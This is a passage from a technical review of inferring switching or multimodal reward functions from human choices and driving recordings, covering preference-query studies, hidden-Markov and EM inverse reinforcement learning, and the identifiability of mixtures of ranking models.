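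The results did not support the second hypothesis. Each participant's two learned reward functions were nearly the same. Both gave speed a large positive weight and closeness to other cars a large negative one, and the weights differed mostly in size, not in direction. Participants sometimes preferred one mode's trajectory and sometimes the other's, but their ratings did not depend significantly on the mode.

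To measure the similarity, Basu and colleagues calculated the reward of the average trajectory in the database under both modes for each participant, and the two results differed by between 6% and 12%. This is a poor measure of how similar two reward functions are. If the average trajectory has a speed and a closeness of 0.5, the weights (2, −1) and (−1, 2) both give it a reward of 0.5, although they describe opposite preferences. The weights (2, −1) and (1.8, −0.9) give it rewards that differ by 10%, although they rank all trajectories identically. The similar directions of the weights are better evidence that the modes were alike.

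Even the difference in the size of the weights may not reflect a difference in preference. Weights can also be smaller when people answer less consistently, perhaps because an unpleasant clip distracted them. Telling these explanations apart requires assumptions about how people choose. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) makes this point about recommender systems, where learning both users' preferences and how they change seems too difficult without a known choice model.

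When the modes are so similar, switching is also very hard to detect from the answers. Suppose the two modes pick A with probabilities of 0.90 and 0.85 instead of 0.9 and 0.2. A clip that lowers the chance that the user is in mode 1 from 80% to 30% then lowers the chance of picking A only from 89% to 86.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this with a standard significance test, a researcher would need about 2,700 answers after each kind of clip. With the original modes, about 27 would be enough. The study found no effect of mode on the ratings, which is what we'd expect with weights this close, whether or not the participants' moods were changing.

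### Why the two modes came out alike

Basu and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that only a tiny part of all possible reward functions produce legal driving, so most of the questions go toward finding that part. Separating two modes within it would take many more. The other is that the simulator may not have been realistic enough to make anyone angry or frustrated.

The first explanation is plausible because of how they generated queries. If one clip shows a crash and the other doesn't, a calm user and an impatient one will both pick the second, so their answers can't be used to tell which mode they are in. A database of random queries probably contains many such pairs. In their 2018 study, which asked people to name the feature behind each choice, Basu and colleagues had avoided this problem by showing only clips that were optimal under one of their 19 plausible reward functions.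 Most questions then compared acceptable ways of driving that people might disagree on. The same approach would have suited a search for modes.

The simulations don't show whether more questions would have been enough. Where Basu and colleagues describe how they drew the true weights, they drew each one independently, which puts the two modes at right angles on average. The modes of a cooperative and a competitive driver who both stay on the road and avoid crashes would be much closer together. Simulating a user who switches between these modes, with 50 questions and then with 600, would show how many it takes to separate them.

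Other results from similar simulators also fit the first explanation. When Bıyık learned a single driving reward for each of ten people, the rewards were very similar, which he attributes to the task mainly capturing natural driving. If this kind of task barely separates different people, it is unlikely to separate two moods of one person. In *MAVERIC*, which used a more immersive simulator, riders did differ in how aggressively they wanted the car to drive.

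The features may also have been too crude. Basu writes that the hand-coded features focused mainly on legal driving, which covers only a small part of what people care about. None of the five features records which car ends up in front, so a user who wants to keep the white car out can express this only indirectly, by preferring clips with more speed or less room. If the user's motive is to keep their place, two sets of weights on these features can't describe the change well.

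The second explanation, about emotion, is harder to assess because Basu and colleagues report no measure of how participants felt. If the context clips annoyed nobody, the study never tested its second hypothesis. If the clips did annoy participants, who still wanted the same driving, the result counts against that hypothesis. Asking "How frustrated are you now?" after each clip would have helped distinguish these cases. Basu takes the first view, writing that the work failed to capture the emotions that change real users' preferences, and calls for more realistic simulators.

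Label switching could have produced the same result even if participants had changed modes. Suppose someone's true weights are (2, −1) and (1, −2), and 60% of the samples have the modes labeled correctly while the rest have them swapped. The averages are then (1.6, −1.4) and (1.4, −1.6), which look like one reward function with a little noise. Basu admits that the ordering rule did not fully prevent label switching in simulation, so it may also have affected the study. Checking the individual samples could settle this. If the two modes differ clearly within each sample and only the averages are alike, label switching caused the similarity.

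The shared starting point could also have made the learned modes more similar. The simulations needed hundreds of queries, so general reward dynamics learned from 50 would contain little information about two separate modes. If a participant then answered only a few more queries, the result would stay close to that starting point.

Lastly, each participant may have had only one reward function. The user in the example gives way to one car and not to the next, but the study offers no evidence that any of the ten participants did this consistently.

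### What the dissertations changed

Basu's dissertation keeps the same model and ten-person study. It mainly adds the final values of r and a more candid account of what went wrong. Basu also suggests that more comparisons per query could make learning easier, and notes that handling more than two modes would need further research because no theory guarantees that the answers are enough to recover the modes.

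Bıyık generalises the method in 2022. Each step of a query can offer more than two clips, and the rewards and mode utilities no longer have to be weighted sums. The experiments still use two clips, weighted sums and the same ten participants, so they add no new evidence about switching. The 2019 paper says in its summary that simulations and user studies show the framework can efficiently learn dynamic preferences, but Bıyık calls the results inconclusive about whether people change their preferences in response to other drivers.

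Bıyık also questions the fixed number of modes. A researcher who collects answers from several people with different aims may know how many reward functions to look for, but knowing this is unrealistic for one person whose preferences change. One could fit models with different numbers of modes and keep the simplest one that performs reasonably well. But the computer could then no longer choose queries while collecting answers, because its selection methods require the number of modes in advance.

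Elsewhere in the dissertation, Bıyık drops the switching rule and learns a mixture of reward functions from rankings of six trajectories. In one study, 24 people ranked attempts to land a simulated spacecraft. Before each ranking, they received one of two instructions, to land softly or to stay in the air as long as possible. The learning method had no access to these instructions. Assigning them guaranteed that there were two modes to find, which the driving study could not guarantee with a context clip alone.

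## Switching rewards inferred from recorded behaviour

Bıyık told participants in a spacecraft-landing task which aim to pursue before each ranking. Ordinary drivers get no such instructions, so researchers looking for modes in recordings have to infer the rewards and the switch times together.

A lasting mood is easier to recognise in a long recording than in a short clip, because a driver who is impatient for ten minutes performs hundreds of consecutive actions in that mode. But the researcher can't choose which situations are recorded, and in many of them a calm driver and a hurried one behave alike.

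### One reward for each trip

The simplest models assume that a person keeps one reward function for a whole trip and may have a different one on the next. *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions* (Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a driver who wants to reach a shop safely one day and rushes to a meeting on another. An "intention" in this literature is the same as a mode.

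If trips were labelled calm or hurried, a researcher could fit a separate reward to each group. Without labels, expectation-maximisation (EM) alternates between grouping the trips and fitting a reward to each group. Suppose the current estimate is that a calm driver lets another car in at 80% of merges and a hurried driver at 20%. On one trip, the driver lets in the first four cars and shuts out the fifth. A calm driver would do this with probability 0.8⁴ × 0.2 = 0.082, and a hurried one with probability 0.2⁴ × 0.8 = 0.0013. If both kinds of trip are equally common, the probability that this trip is calm is 98%. EM then refits both rewards, giving the trip a weight of 0.98 in the calm group and 0.02 in the hurried group, and regroups the trips using the new rewards.

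Babeş-Vroman and colleagues tested the method in grid worlds (small simulated maps made of squares) and in a simple highway simulator. The result can depend on the starting guess, so *LiMIIRL* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2021) first clusters demonstrations with similar features.

Once the groups exist, a car can use the start of a new trip to calculate how probable each reward is. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues then average the rewards in proportion to these probabilities and plan with the result. This makes sense only if the rewards are on the same scale, which can't be determined from choices alone. Suppose the fitted weights on speed and closeness are (1, −2) for calm trips and (2, −1) for hurried ones. If both are equally probable, the average is (1.5, −1.5). But if the only change is that the driver chooses more consistently when hurried, the second fit might be (10, −5), making the average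 (5.5, −3.5). Speed now has a larger weight than closeness, although the two rewards are still equally probable.

Ramponi and colleagues (2020) group people instead of trips, since researchers often know who was driving. In 2021 researchers applied this method to people driving on a simulated three-lane motorway. The drivers decided only when to change lanes, while the simulator controlled their speed and distance to other cars. The method assigns each driver a single reward, so it can distinguish fast drivers from careful ones but can't detect when the same driver is fast on some days and careful on others.

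### A reward that changes during a trip

Suppose a driver lets in four cars and then blocks the next four. Under the estimates above, both modes explain the trip equally well, so a model with one reward per trip gives the whole trip half weight in estimating each mode's reward. This makes the two estimated rewards more similar, even though the trip is good evidence that the rewards differ.

Nguyen, Low and Jaillet (2015), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Locally Consistent Reward Functions*, let the reward change at any step. In their example, a driver is taking the motorway to a food centre for lunch and switches to another route when an electronic toll comes into effect. They use a hidden Markov model, in which the next mode depends on the current one and each action depends on the mode at that moment. Nobody observes the modes. The fit works as follows:

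1. Start with a guess for each mode's reward weights and for the probabilities of switching.
2. For every moment in the recordings, calculate how probable each mode is, given what the driver did before, at and after that moment.
3. Refit each mode's reward to all the recordings, weighting each action by the probability that the driver was in that mode. Update the switching probabilities from the expected number of switches.
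4. Return to step 2 with the new estimates, and stop when the fit no longer improves.

The second step distinguishes this method from sorting actions one by one. Suppose a driver lets a car in, shuts the next one out and lets the third one in. Taken alone, the second action implies a 20% probability that the driver is calm. But if a mode has a 90% chance of persisting from one merge to the next, the actions on either side raise this to 67%, so the model treats the second merge as a probable lapse by a calm driver. If the driver had shut out the third car too, the probability would still be 20%.

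A car that has to react at the second merge doesn't yet have data from the third, so it would estimate the probability at 42%. Modes that look clear in a finished recording can therefore be uncertain during the drive.

Each round of EM improves the fit or leaves it unchanged, but it can converge to a poor solution. Nguyen and colleagues ran EM from 20 random starting points and kept the best solution. They then used the Viterbi algorithm, which finds the most probable sequence of modes, to divide each trajectory into segments.

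Nguyen and colleagues' model also lets the situation influence switching. Basu and colleagues let switching depend on the features of the last clip, but in the version they tested, the current mode had no effect on the next one. In Nguyen and colleagues' model it does, so a mode can persist. In one simulated grid world, a traveller heading for a destination almost never turned back on open ground, but did so with a probability of 27% at a barrier. When Nguyen and colleagues deleted every trajectory that passed one particular barrier, the fitted rule still predicted the switching there accurately.

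### Fifty-nine taxi trips

A test on real data used GPS records from 59 taxis in Singapore that had all travelled between the same two places. The map had 193 road segments. The reward had seven features, one for each of six named roads and one for the remaining distance to the destination. The taxi's speed could influence switching between rewards.

The fit produced two rewards. One had a weight of −49.0 on distance to the destination, and Nguyen and colleagues interpret it as driving there directly. The other had a weight of −9.2 on distance and large positive weights on two roads, and they interpret it as an intention to make a detour. Drivers almost never left the direct mode, but they tended to stay in the detour mode at low speed and leave it at high speed. A model that assigned a single reward to each trip fitted the data less well, and both of its rewards resembled the direct one.

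The better fit is weak evidence of switching, because the switching model is more flexible and the score covered all 59 trips, including those used to fit the model. The role of speed is also unclear. In the trip that Nguyen and colleagues show, the taxi starts slowly on an uphill slip road and speeds up after turning off. Since every taxi started from the same place, low speed may only indicate the beginning of the route. Weights on named roads also can't be used to predict what a driver would do in another part of the city, unlike weights on the speed limits and lane counts that Ziebart and colleagues used. The features concern only the choice of roads, so this experiment can't show whether anyone's trade-off between speed and distance from other cars changed.

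### A recurrent network in place of the Markov chain

A Markov chain with a calm and a hurried mode doesn't record how often a driver has been cut off. Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, or PRISM, replace the chain with a recurrent neural network. It processes a recording step by step and maintains a summary of everything so far, from which it calculates the probability f of each mode. Training maximises

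sum over steps i and modes k of p(i, k) × [log f(i, k) + log P(action i in mode k)]

Here p(i, k) is the current estimate of the probability that the person was in mode k at step i. It is proportional to f(i, k) times the probability of the person's action in that mode. The first logarithm depends only on the network and the second only on the rewards, so the method can update them separately. It can also fit each mode's reward separately, using a direct formula instead of a gradual search. The method is still EM, but with the standard recurrent network, later actions no longer revise the estimate for an earlier step. In the merging example, PRISM would have to estimate the person's mode at the second merge without using the third.

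Sheng and colleagues tested PRISM in three domains, none of which is driving. In the first, a simulated traveller has a hidden frustration counter that rises by one at every barrier. The probability of giving up is 0.15 times the count, capped at 0.9, so it is 45% after three barriers. PRISM predicted held-out trajectories best, followed closely by a Markov-chain method. It also recovered the values of the squares most accurately when the traveller was giving up, with an error of 5.60, compared with 6.12 for the Markov chain and 6.74 for a single reward. When the traveller was heading for the goal, the single reward had the lowest error, 2.06 against PRISM's 2.40, although Sheng and colleagues describe PRISM as best in both cases.

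The second domain is a maze with 127 positions, which ten thirsty mice explored in the dark for seven hours. With three modes, PRISM's average log-likelihood on held-out data was −0.65, compared with −0.73 for SWIRL, an earlier method that includes a fixed stretch of history. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of 52% and 48% for each move the mice made. The three modes looked like seeking water, going home and exploring.

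In the third domain, people steered a robot arm by remote control. Sheng and colleagues reduced the camera images to 2,048 states and the movements to 32 actions. Four modes corresponded roughly to approaching or leaving an object, grasping it, carrying it and idling.

The modes PRISM finds are mostly stages of a task. Someone who grasps a cup and then carries it has not necessarily changed their preferences. Applied to driving, PRISM might likewise separate overtaking from lane keeping, though a driver could do both with the same weights on speed, distance and comfort. Finding separate calm and hurried modes of overtaking would suggest that the weights differ between them.

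### How many modes to fit

EM requires the number of modes to be set in advance. Nguyen and colleagues tried three for the taxis, but went back to two because two of the three rewards were similar. *Inverse Reinforce Learning with Nonparametric Behavior Clustering* (Rajasekaran, Zhang and Fu, 2017) instead uses a non-parametric method, which infers the number of groups from the data.

Another approach is to add modes until predictions on held-out data stop improving. The table shows PRISM's held-out log-likelihood, where numbers closer to zero are better.

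| Modes | Mouse maze | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.87 | −2.52 |
| 2 | −0.76 | −1.81 |
| 3 | −0.65 | −1.43 |
| 4 | −0.59 | −1.17 |
| 5 | −0.55 | −0.97 |
| 6 | −0.52 | −0.82 |

Both columns keep improving as modes are added. Sheng and colleagues chose three modes for the mice, citing a plateau from four onwards, the two obvious activities in the maze, and the comparison with SWIRL. They chose four for the robot arm because the segments became too short to interpret with five or more. Both choices are sensible, but they depend partly on what the researchers expected to find.

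The scores may also make extra modes look better than they are. In the maze, the network's input at each step includes the move the mouse made at that step. If the held-out score uses the resulting mode probabilities, the network can select a mode that matches the move it is supposed to predict, and extra modes give it more ways to do so. For example, a driver might merge ahead or behind with equal probability, and a model might have one mode for each choice, both 90% reliable. A network that receives the driver's choice as input can select the matching mode every time and score 90%, although nobody could predict the choice with better than 50% accuracy.

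### Regimes in car-following

Zhang, Wu and Sun (2025), in *Markov Regime-Switching Intelligent Driver Model for Interpretable Car-Following Behavior*, did look for switching in real driving. From drone recordings of German motorways, they selected 100 pairs of cars in which one followed the other for more than 50 seconds. They described the follower with the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for acceleration:

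acceleration = a × [1 − (v / v₀)^δ − (s* / s)²]

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ its desired speed, a its maximum acceleration, s the gap to the car in front and s* the desired gap. When both cars are travelling at the same speed, the desired gap is a minimum distance plus that speed multiplied by a time headway in seconds.

The model has two hidden variables. The driving regime determines the parameters in the formula, and the traffic scenario describes the typical speed, gap and difference in speed between the two cars. Each variable has five values, which makes 25 combinations, and a table gives the probability of moving from any combination to any other. The regimes were as follows, with the desired gap calculated for two cars travelling at 10 metres per second.

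| Regime | Desired speed (m/s) | Time headway (s) | Maximum acceleration (m/s²) | Desired gap at 10 m/s (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious following | 31.5 | 1.60 | 0.13 | 20.3 |
| Aggressive following | 34.1 | 0.44 | 0.90 | 5.6 |
| Congested cruising | 11.3 | 3.09 | 0.07 | 41.1 |
| Steady-state following | 33.1 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 11.2 |
| High-speed seeking | 42.1 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 8.3 |

A driver may keep a larger gap only because the traffic has thinned out, so separating driver from traffic is useful. All five regimes occurred in the fastest traffic scenario, so traffic as the model measures it did not determine how people drove.

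The typical error in acceleration was 0.40 m/s² with a single regime and ranged from 0.08 to 0.33 m/s² with five, depending on the regime. Zhang and colleagues measured these errors on the same recordings they used to fit the model, which they had also set up to favour small errors. They illustrate the result with four individual drives and give no score for drivers left out of the fit.

Some of the parameters are also poorly determined. In the scenario called high-speed cruising, the average speed was only 10.2 m/s (37 km/h). At 10 m/s, with the usual exponent δ of 4, a desired speed of 31.5 m/s lowers the acceleration by 1% of its maximum, and one of 42.1 m/s lowers it by 0.3%. The two desired speeds are therefore hard to tell apart using data from slow traffic.

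The more important limitation for reward inference is that the regimes describe how a driver accelerates behind another car, not the driver's reward, so a planner can't use them to tell whether the driver would rather change lanes. A headway that shrinks from 1.60 to 0.44 seconds could mean that the driver has become impatient, stopped paying attention or concluded that the car in front won't brake. Inferring a reward would require a further model of why the driver accelerates this way.

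### The fewest switches that fit

If the reward may change at every moment, recordings constrain it very little. Suppose a driver moves into the left lane with a probability of 73%. The driver may value the move itself at 1. Or they may not care about the move but value being in the left lane a moment later at 1, whatever they do there. Both drivers behave identically at both moments. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, start from a general formula for this ambiguity:

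reward at time t = log P(action at t) + V(t) − γ × expected V(t + 1)

V(t) is the value of the future from the current situation, and γ is the discount factor. For any choice of V that is zero at the end, the formula gives a sequence of rewards that reproduces the behaviour exactly. There are infinitely many such sequences, and in most of them the reward changes all the time.

Choosing among them requires a further assumption. Shehab and colleagues look for the sequence with the fewest switches. Their algorithm starts at the end of the recorded period and works backwards, extending an interval for as long as one constant reward can explain all the behaviour in it. When no constant reward can, it records a switch and begins a new interval. They proved that the algorithm always finds the smallest possible number of switches and runs efficiently.

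The test used a grid world with 25 squares, 50 time steps and five switches at random times. The table gives averages over ten random reward functions. The last column measures how well the inferred intervals match the true ones, with 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for random guessing.

| Trajectories | Switches found | Match with the true intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 1.1 | 0.39 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.5 | 0.73 |
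| 4,000,000 | 4.8 | 0.97 |
| 8,000,000 | 5.0 | 1.00 |

With too little data, the method finds too few switches, which is the safer error if the goal is to avoid mistaking noise for a change of mood. But it needs eight million trips, which would take a person who commutes twice a day about 11,000 years. It needs so many because it estimates the probability of each action separately for every square and time step. It also assumes that the rewards change at the same time steps in every trajectory, whereas a driver may lose patience after two minutes on Monday and after ten on Tuesday.

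The hidden Markov model infers modes separately for each trajectory, so switching times can differ between trajectories. A high probability of staying in the same mode makes frequent switches unlikely, and for the mouse data, Sheng and colleagues also penalised abrupt changes between steps. Both are softer versions of the assumption that switches are rare, and all versions would miss a driver who really does become angry for three seconds.

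### Evidence from real drivers

The method of Ramponi and colleagues also has a version for one person whose reward changes over time. It divides a long series of trajectories into a given number of consecutive periods, each with its own reward. The researchers who had used the original method on motorway drivers tested this version on the operator who decides how much water to release from a dam on Lake Como.

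*Learning Curve of Taxi Drivers* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2019) infers changing rewards from the trajectories of more than 17,000 taxi drivers. It compares how the preferences of different groups of drivers developed over time. The features include the number of pick-ups, average trip length, and distance to Shenzhen's railway station and airport. These features concern how drivers earn money, and a change in drivers' preferences over them could come from learning where the passengers are.

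Among these studies, the 59 taxi trips in Singapore come closest to testing switching rewards within a real drive, but none of them infers how a real driver's trade-off between speed, distance and comfort changes during a trip. The usual motorway recordings are poorly suited to this because they cover only one short trip per car. Recordings from inside a car could cover months of one person's driving, but to check the inferred modes, researchers would still need a record of when that person was in a hurry.

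## What choice data can reveal about modes

Without a record of when a person was calm or hurried, a researcher has to infer the modes from the choices alone. More data reduces errors due to chance, but it doesn't help distinguish two sets of modes if each possible choice has the same probability under both.

A model is identifiable if the exact probability of every answer would determine its parameters. In a mixture model, the parameters are each mode's reward function and the share of answers that come from it. Swapping the labels of the modes doesn't count as a difference. Generic identifiability is a weaker property that allows exceptions if parameters drawn at random would have zero probability of being one. Most of the theorems are about groups of people, but they also apply to one person's modes if each answer comes independently from one of the modes.

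### Four merges that must be ranked together

*MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for sorting people's rankings of chatbot answers into groups, gives a small example of non-identifiability. The example works equally well with four merges, A, B, C and D. Suppose two users each split their time equally between two modes and rank the merges from best to worst without mistakes.

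| | Mode 1 | Mode 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First user | A, B, C, D | B, A, D, C |
| Second user | A, B, D, C | B, A, C, D |

Both users always prefer A and B to C and D, and they prefer A to B half the time and C to D half the time. Rankings of three merges don't distinguish them either. For example, both always rank A above C and D, and put C ahead of D half the time. Only rankings of all four merges distinguish them, because the first user never gives the order A, B, D, C.

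The users differ in which preferences occur together. When they prefer A to B, the first user also prefers C to D, but the second prefers D to C. If a car with the wrong model of the user asked about A and B to find out the user's mode, and then chose between C and D, it would be wrong every time. Two comparisons made in the same mode would reveal this connection, but separate answers from unknown modes can't.

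A context clip could also reveal which preferences belong to the same mode. If a clip gives mode 1 an 80% probability, both users choose A over B 80% of the time, but the first user chooses C over D 80% of the time and the second only 20%. The hierarchical queries of Basu and colleagues have to rely on this effect because, in the version they tested, the mode doesn't depend on earlier modes and the two answers in a query don't share a mode.

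### Why the theorems seem to disagree

Basu and colleagues write that pairwise comparisons can be used to learn only a single reward function, citing *Learning a Mixture of Two Multinomial Logits* (Chierichetti, Kumar and Tomkins, 2018). But *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves that pairwise comparisons are generically enough to learn two. The theorems are compatible because the 2018 one shows only that pairwise comparisons sometimes fail.

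Its proof constructs different users who, given any pair of options, all choose each one 50% of the time. The table applies the construction to merging ahead of a van, merging behind it and waiting. Each mode accounts for half of the answers.

| User | Mode 1 | Mode 2 | Chooses waiting when offered all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impatient or cautious | Prefers either merge to waiting, 9 to 1 | Prefers waiting to either merge, 9 to 1 | 44% |
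| Ahead or behind | Prefers ahead to waiting and waiting to behind, 9 to 1 each | The reverse | 10% |
| Indifferent | No preference | No preference | 33% |

The construction works for any set of three or more options, but only if the modes have exactly equal shares. If the modes had shares of 60% and 40%, the first user would still choose merging ahead over merging behind 50% of the time, but the second would do so 60% of the time.

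Zhang and colleagues proved that such exceptions are infinitely rare for two modes with unknown shares and at least five options. With n options, each mode has n − 1 unknown differences in reward, and the share adds one more unknown, for a total of 2n − 1. Comparing every pair of options gives n(n − 1)/2 percentages. Four options are too few because they give only six percentages for seven unknowns, while five options give ten percentages for nine unknowns.

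Having enough equations doesn't guarantee a unique solution, so Zhang and colleagues rewrote the equations as polynomials and used a computer to solve one numerical example with five options. It had exactly two solutions, the true modes and the same modes with their labels swapped. They then used algebraic geometry to extend the result to almost all other cases. The theorem doesn't cover modes with exactly equal shares, because such cases are infinitely rare. A separate result for known shares covers a 70:30 split, and Zhang and colleagues write that the same procedure can check other splits.

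*Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (Zhao, Piech and Xia, 2016) studies complete rankings. A ranking is more informative than the same number of separate comparisons because all of it comes from one mode. Even so, the paper proves that a mixture of k modes is not identifiable from rankings of 2k − 1 or fewer options. The proof uses reward functions under which all options but one are equally good, so only the remaining option's position is informative. With so few positions, two different mixtures can give that option the same probability of taking each position.

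For two modes, rankings of four options are always enough. For more modes, Zhao and colleagues proved generic identifiability from rankings of m options if m is at least 6 and

k ≤ ⌊(m − 2)/2⌋!

The brackets mean rounding down, and the exclamation mark is a factorial (3! = 3 × 2 × 1). Researchers found four voting blocs in an Irish election from rankings of five candidates. But four blocs are not identifiable from so few candidates, so a different set of blocs might explain the votes equally well.

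In *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders*, Zhao and Xia (2019) showed that two modes are also identifiable if people pick their favourite from sets of two, three and four options instead of ranking them.

| Source | Data | Result | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chierichetti and colleagues | Choices from pairs and triples | For two equally common modes, pairs can fail, but pairs and triples together always suffice | Learning modes with unequal shares |
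| Zhang and colleagues | Separate comparisons among at least five options | Two modes are generically identifiable | More modes, and how much data is enough |
| Zhao and colleagues | Complete rankings | k modes can fail with 2k − 1 or fewer options, and are generically identifiable under the factorial bound | Whether 2k options always suffice for more than two modes |
| Zhao and Xia | Rankings of four, or choices from sets of two, three and four | Two modes are always identifiable | The same question for choices with more modes |

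### Unlimited data and real data

Identifiability assumes that the researcher knows every probability exactly. Another example from Chierichetti and colleagues shows how far this can be from practice. Suppose merging ahead competes with up to three equally good alternatives. User X usually mildly dislikes merging ahead, choosing it over any one alternative with odds of 4 to 9, but a third of the time X strongly prefers it, with odds of 64 to 1. User Y usually likes merging ahead, with odds of 4 to 1, but refuses to do it a third of the time.

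| | Merges ahead with one alternative | With two alternatives | With three alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| User X | 53.3% | 44.4% | 40.4% |
| User Y | 53.3% | 44.4% | 38.1% |

These users have nearly opposite modes, but a researcher can't distinguish them by offering only two or three options at a time. With four options, the researcher would need about 3,400 answers for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

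Averaging over the modes doesn't avoid the problem. X's average reward for merging ahead is higher than for the alternatives, while Y's is far lower. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) makes the general point that it is impossible to learn the average reward of differing users from anonymous preferences. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes similar work by Chidambaram and colleagues, who conclude that choices between two options can be insufficient and argue for richer answers.

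More ordinary modes can be even harder to detect. Suppose a user has weights of (2, −1) on speed and closeness half the time and (1, −2) the other half, and compares merging ahead (A), merging behind (B) and waiting (C). The user prefers A to B 46.4% of the time and B to C 60.7% of the time. If the user had a single reward function, these percentages would imply a preference for A over C 57.2% of the time. The actual figure is 56.6%. Detecting this difference would take about 50,000 comparisons of A and C, even if the researcher knew the other two percentages exactly.

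Linked answers are far more informative. If the user answers "A or C?" twice in the same mode, the answers agree 56.3% of the time. With one fixed reward function and the same overall percentages, they would agree 50.9% of the time. About 660 pairs of answers would be enough to detect the difference. It takes that many because these modes are fairly similar and the user is inconsistent in both.

The theorems let every option have its own reward, whereas driving studies usually assume a weighted sum of features. With five features, two modes have only 11 unknowns (ten weights and a share), however many trajectories the researcher shows. This should make learning easier, but it doesn't remove every exception. If two equally common modes have exactly opposite weights, such as (1, −1) and (−1, 1), the user chooses each option 50% of the time in every comparison. Real drivers' modes are unlikely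 to have opposite weights on every feature, but they might on one, such as overtaking. Drivers would then look indifferent in comparisons that differ only in that feature, so the researcher also has to ask how they trade it off against other features.

Adding modes adds unknowns. By the same count as before, three modes need at least seven options, and even that may not be enough. In a synthetic test, Li and colleagues trained a language model to sort rankings into two, three or four hidden groups. With pairs of options, the model did no better than random guessing for three or four groups, but it recovered the groups from longer rankings. Part of the difficulty is that one comparison gives little information about which group it came from, even if the groups' preferences are known.

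Li and colleagues lengthen short rankings by generating extra answers and assuming that people would rank them last. A driving study might similarly add clips of crashes to each query. But if everyone ranks the crashes last in every mode, the clips add no information about which acceptable merge a hurried person prefers.

### Learning modes from rankings

*Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (Myers, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) turned the theory of rankings into a method for robots. It includes Bıyık's spacecraft-landing study. One of its motivations is that a usually timid driver may drive more aggressively when in a hurry, but none of its experiments involved driving.

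The method treats a ranking as a series of choices. The person picks the best of K trajectories, then the best of the rest, and so on. Each choice follows the exponential formula with the reward of the person's current mode. Under the weights (2, −1), the probability of ranking the three ways of joining the motorway A, B, C is 0.457 × 0.690, or about 32%. Under (1, −2), it is 13%. If both modes are equally common, there is a 71% probability that a person who gives this ranking was in the first mode, compared with 59% for a person who only said they preferred A to B.

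Myers and colleagues extend the factorial bound to collections with more than K trajectories, from which the computer picks K for each query. For M modes, the condition is

M ≤ ⌊(K − 2)/2⌋!

The guaranteed number of modes is therefore 2! = 2 with K = 6 and 3! = 6 with K = 8, but the two extra clips also raise the number of possible rankings from 720 to 40,320. The person has to watch eight clips and remember them well enough to put them in order, all while staying in the same mode. That seems plausible for someone in a hurry all morning, but less so for a driver whose anger passes in seconds.

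In simulations with two modes and six trajectories per query, the two-mode model's error fell over 15 rankings. A model with one reward function did not improve, and in some runs it did very badly because the two true reward functions were far apart. Myers and colleagues also tested ways of choosing queries. In the spacecraft task, choosing queries by information gain took about 35% fewer rankings than random selection and about 60% fewer than volume removal.

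In the spacecraft study, 24 people each gave 40 rankings, 15 for each of two ways of choosing queries and ten to test the results. Choosing queries by information gain took nine or ten rankings to match the accuracy that random selection reached after 15. In a second study, 26 people worked in pairs, ranking videos of a robot arm putting a banana on one of three shelves, and the computer had no data on which of the two had answered. Learning was again faster with information gain, but the saving was only about 10%.

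These results show that rankings can be used to learn two reward functions when two are known to exist, but not how to find out whether one person has two. Myers and colleagues suggest fitting models with different numbers of modes to find the right number, but their simulation suggests this could be difficult. When there were five true modes, the models with five and seven modes predicted best, and only the model with one mode did significantly worse. Comparing predictions could therefore rule out a single reward function without showing how many there were.

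That simulation also used rankings of six, which are outside the bound for five modes. This is consistent with the theory because the bound is sufficient but not necessary. The rewards were weighted sums of three features, so there were far fewer unknowns than if every trajectory had its own reward.

### Four explanations for two opposite answers

A user who lets the white car in and later closes the gap in what looks like the same situation may have switched modes, but at least three other explanations fit both answers.

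| Explanation | What it predicts | Test that would separate it |
|---|---|---|
| Noise: one fixed reward, inconsistent choices | Reversals are as common a minute apart as a week apart, and most common when the options are nearly equal | Repeat the same query at short and long intervals |
| Switched reward | Answers to several different questions change together and may stay changed for a while | Show different context clips before identical queries about several trade-offs |
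| Missing situation feature | The answer depends on something in the scene that the features omit, such as rain or which car ends up in front | Change that one thing and keep the rest fixed, then add it to a static model and predict held-out answers |
| Changed foresight | The answer reverses only when an option has consequences that come later | Compare clips that stop early with clips that show the consequences |

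Researchers can start by repeating queries to distinguish a user whose choices depend on mode from one who is indifferent. If a user lets the car in 90% of the time when calm and 10% when hurried, and is in each mode half the time, two answers given in the same mode agree 82% of the time. An indifferent user's answers agree 50% of the time. About 20 pairs of repeats would usually be enough to distinguish the two users. If the mode changes between days, the first user's agreement also falls to 50% for repeats on different days. Researchers should disguise the repeats, for example by changing the colours of the cars, because people who remember their first answer may give it again.

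Forced choices can make indifference look like disagreement. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines whether conflicting answers reflect lasting differences in preference, a lack of preference hidden by the forced choice, or both. An "about equal" button would help distinguish these explanations, because an indifferent user would press it often, while a user with strong preferences in both modes would rarely need it.

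Agreement between repeats doesn't prove that the reward function switches, because other influences on choices can also persist. A tired driver may not look as far ahead for an hour, and rain may last all afternoon. Identical queries rule out a missing feature of the clips in the query as the explanation, but the user could still have one fixed reward function that depends on what happened in the context clip.

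Asking about several trade-offs after each context clip can help separate these explanations. Suppose the user lets the white car in 90% of the time in one mode and 20% in the other, and stays behind a slow lorry 80% and 60% of the time, respectively. Under a two-mode model, if a context clip lowers the first figure from 90% to 55%, halfway between the modes, it must also lower the second halfway, from 80% to 70%. This is because the clip affects both answers only through the probability of being in each mode. Under a fixed reward with separate terms for the previous clip, the two answers could change by unrelated amounts. The test requires good estimates of both modes, so it would work best with a user whose answers change a lot.

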